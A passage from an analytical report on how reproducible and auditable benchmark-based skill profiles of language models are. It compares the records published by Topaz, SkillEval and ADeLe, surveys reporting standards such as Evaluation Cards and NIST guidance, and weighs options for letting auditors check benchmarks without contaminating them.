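Three of the four implied LiveCodeBench scores agree with those on Vals AI. Mistral's, at 60.2%, is almost twice the Vals AI figure, which explains Mistral's implausibly high code score. With the Vals AI figure, that code score would fall from 0.593 to 0.388, below Llama's 0.433. The same equations give Mistral a believable 32% on SWE-bench Verified. A table of raw scores, with a source for each, would have let any reader trace the 60.2% without solving equations.

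Simple checks can also catch small errors. On the ADeLe project page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gives a total of 16,108 questions in the text and 16,308 in the table. The table also lists the number of questions for each subject, so a reader can trace the difference to MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects add up to 5,431 questions but have a printed subtotal of 5,631.

### Re-running the tests

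Anyone repeating a test needs the exact version of the model and the benchmark, the prompt, the temperature, the limit on answer length, the tools, the scaffold, the name of the company that ran the model, and the grading program. Names alone are often ambiguous. Okamoto and colleagues' benchmark descriptions give the sizes of the full SWE-bench and GPQA, while their table of weights names the subsets SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. If the profiler used those descriptions, it assigned weights to the full benchmarks, and Topaz applied them to scores on the subsets. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems, so anyone checking a score on it also needs the dates of the problems covered.

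An outsider who repeats a test also has to know how close the new score should be to the published one. The usual standard error is too wide for this because it includes variation from the choice of questions, and a repeat uses the same questions. Evaluators should therefore also publish how much scores varied between their own runs.

Developers eventually withdraw old models, and then nobody can repeat the test. The original answers to each question are the only evidence left, so they are worth storing from the start. Epoch AI already publishes logs of such answers for most of its own tests, and Arda and colleagues note that the Open LLM Leaderboard released right-or-wrong marks for each question and thousands of models. Their study uses marks from the RouterEval dataset, which seems to contain a mark for every pair of model and question. But their paper does not describe the prompts and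 settings that produced the answers.

### Challenging the skill labels

A critic who disagrees about which skills a benchmark tests needs the same skill definitions, full prompt and sample questions as the profiler, along with the weights and the reasons for them. Okamoto and colleagues print the prompt but leave out the definitions of the eight skills "for brevity", so a reader can't tell whether the profiler was supposed to count reading a chart as logic, factual knowledge or neither. They also don't identify the sample questions.

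Topaz's routing log does not fill these gaps. It contains the developer's settings, each model's match score and cost penalty for each step, and the final choice. A developer can use it to confirm that the router picked the model with the highest final score. But as the paper describes it, the log starts from the match scores and leaves out the benchmark results behind them. If Mistral's 60.2% went into a match score, the log would not show it.

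The log also contains little to base the written explanations on. Under the prompt, the language model must name the skills in which the chosen model excels and leave out raw numbers, but the paper does not list the models' separate skill scores among the contents of the log. This may be why Claude Opus 4.5 was credited with superior logic when Gemini 3 Pro had the higher logic score.

SkillEval's labels are easier to reproduce. Arda and colleagues print the complete labelling prompt, including its examples of good and bad labels, and name the programs that grouped the labels into skills. But they show sample questions for only four of the 100 skills, and they don't prompt the profiler to give reasons.

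ADeLe is the easiest of the three to challenge on this point, because anyone can read its rubrics, rate a question and compare the result with GPT-4o's rating. According to the *Dataset Card for ADeLe*, every question in version 1.0 comes with its ratings, but users must log in and accept conditions before downloading them. Microsoft says further experiments and annotations are on GitHub.

The table shows what the three projects' papers and ADeLe's public pages provide.

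| Record | Topaz | SkillEval | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results behind the profiles | Maximum scores and names of websites | Name of the dataset with all the marks | Curves of each model's success by level |
| Versions and dates | Month of collection, no date for each score | Benchmarks named, no test dates | Numbered version of the question set |
| Prompts and settings of the tests | No | No | Prompts requested from people who contribute results |
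| Skill labels | All weights | Examples | Ratings of every question, after login |
| Labelling instructions | Prompt without skill definitions | Complete prompt | All 18 rubrics |
| Reasons for the labels | No | No | Rubrics describe what each level requires |
| Treatment of missing data | No | No gaps apparent | Rules for removing doubtful questions |
| Uncertainty | No | Variation between training runs, no margin for each score | Profiles refitted on a smaller set of questions |
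| Code | No address in the paper | GitHub address in the paper | GitHub page with annotations and experiments |

### Cards, shared formats and official guidance

Several groups have tried to standardize these records. BenchmarkCards are short, structured descriptions of benchmarks, and a later program, Auto-BenchmarkCards, uses a language model to fill them in from papers and online catalogues. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public collection for test results, including results for single questions. It can convert the output of common testing programs such as Inspect. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a concise summary to go with an evaluation.

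*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, combines benchmark descriptions, test results and model information on one public website. The website traces each score to what it measures. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to Artificial Analysis, then to the 500-question subset MATH-500, and finally to accuracy as the measure. It also matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and warns readers when a score lacks the details needed to repeat the test.

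Reuel and colleagues used the website to survey about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They counted a result as repeatable only if it came with the temperature and maximum answer length and, for tests of agents, details of the scaffold, plan and limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these. The plan and limits were always missing for tests of agents. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation, equivalent to three of 28 fields.

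Developers reported fewer settings than outside evaluators. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing details may be in a technical report or code repository that the survey's software didn't capture, so 96.5% probably overestimates what developers never published, though it is a fair measure of what a reader of the collected records can find. The basic settings are also a minimal standard, because they leave out the hardware and the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

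Outsiders rarely have a second result to compare with the first. In one survey, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The survey does not separate differences due to chance from those due to set-up, but someone building a profile has reason to be cautious about copying a single published score.

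The cards describe benchmarks, models and tests, but an outsider cannot check a skill profile from them alone. The profile's builder also has to publish the weights that turn test results into skill scores.

Official guidance has a similar limit. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to choosing and running benchmarks and to analysing and reporting the results. A companion document, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks to show how evaluators can estimate the uncertainty of a score more precisely.

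*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it as a guide for third-party evaluators. The network asks evaluators to write down what they expect each benchmark to measure, to inspect questions by hand where possible, and to compare automatic grading with human judgements on a representative sample. It also asks them to record any change they make to a prompt or grading rule, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

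Two pieces of this advice apply to skill profiles. Evaluators should measure the parts of a composite ability separately, or at least keep them from distorting the result. They should also grade all models by the same rules, even when they give each model a different prompt to bring out its best performance. But the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, which includes dividing a GPQA Diamond score into logic, knowledge and mathematics, so a builder could follow every recommendation on running the test and still choose poor weights.

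### Letting auditors in without teaching the models

OpenAI's reviewers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tasks, the hidden tests and the human fixes. Models had learned some of the fixes because the same material was public. Publishing more of a benchmark makes it easier to check, but may shorten the time for which it measures what a model can do on new work.

Raw scores, dates, settings and skill weights reveal no questions, so publishing them doesn't risk contamination. Evaluators can also publish a table of right and wrong marks that identifies each question by number instead of by its text. From that table, an outsider could calculate the standard error of the gap between two models or run Land and Bikel's search for wrong answer keys. If the builder adds the skill labels for each numbered question, an outsider could also refit a cognitive diagnosis model.

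The text of the questions is harder to share safely. One compromise is to share it under conditions. Users of the ADeLe dataset promise not to post examples online, and anyone who trains a model on the data is asked to report it. These terms cannot protect questions that were already public, such as those from MMLU-Pro. *Agents Last Exam* restricts access to the reference outputs used for grading. Each request is approved by hand, and people who break the rules can be removed from the leaderboard. Such conditions deter careless copying, but they can fail if even one person posts the file.

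Private test sets give stronger protection, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of contamination. But outsiders then have to take the questions and the answer key on trust. A reader without access to FrontierMath's problems, for example, could hardly have found the errors that Epoch AI corrected. Outsiders also can't judge whether the skill labels fit the questions. When a developer runs its own model for the test, the questions are not fully secret either, because they pass through the developer's computers.

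A trusted evaluator can hold the questions and test everybody's models under the same conditions. NIST has started such a programme, AITE. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it uses test data the models have not seen and begins with models that process both images and text. The evaluator has no model of its own to promote, but it can still make mistakes in the questions or the grading. To reduce that risk, it could let a second organization inspect everything in confidence and publish its objections. Subject experts could assign skill weights, also in confidence, and the evaluator could publish how far they disagreed. Readers would still depend on the judgement of the people with access.

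With **delayed release**, the makers keep the questions private while the benchmark is in use and publish them, with the models' answers, when they replace it. Outsiders can then check everything, but until then they can check no more than they can with a private test set. By the time they find a fault, developers may have chosen models based on the faulty scores, and some of those models may no longer be available to retest. The makers could also quietly correct questions before the release. To rule this out, they can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, on the day of the test. Anyone can later recalculate the hash from the released file, and even a small change would produce a different one.

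Benchmark makers can also publish a random sample of questions and keep the rest private. Suppose they release 50 of 500 questions and reviewers find five of them faulty. The estimated fault rate for the whole benchmark is then 10%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2% and 18%. That range is too wide to correct a model's score, but a sample of this size would reveal a fault rate as high as FrontierMath's 42%. A critic could also use the 50 questions to judge the skill weights, with ten times as much material as Topaz's profiler could receive, while the other 450 questions stayed private.
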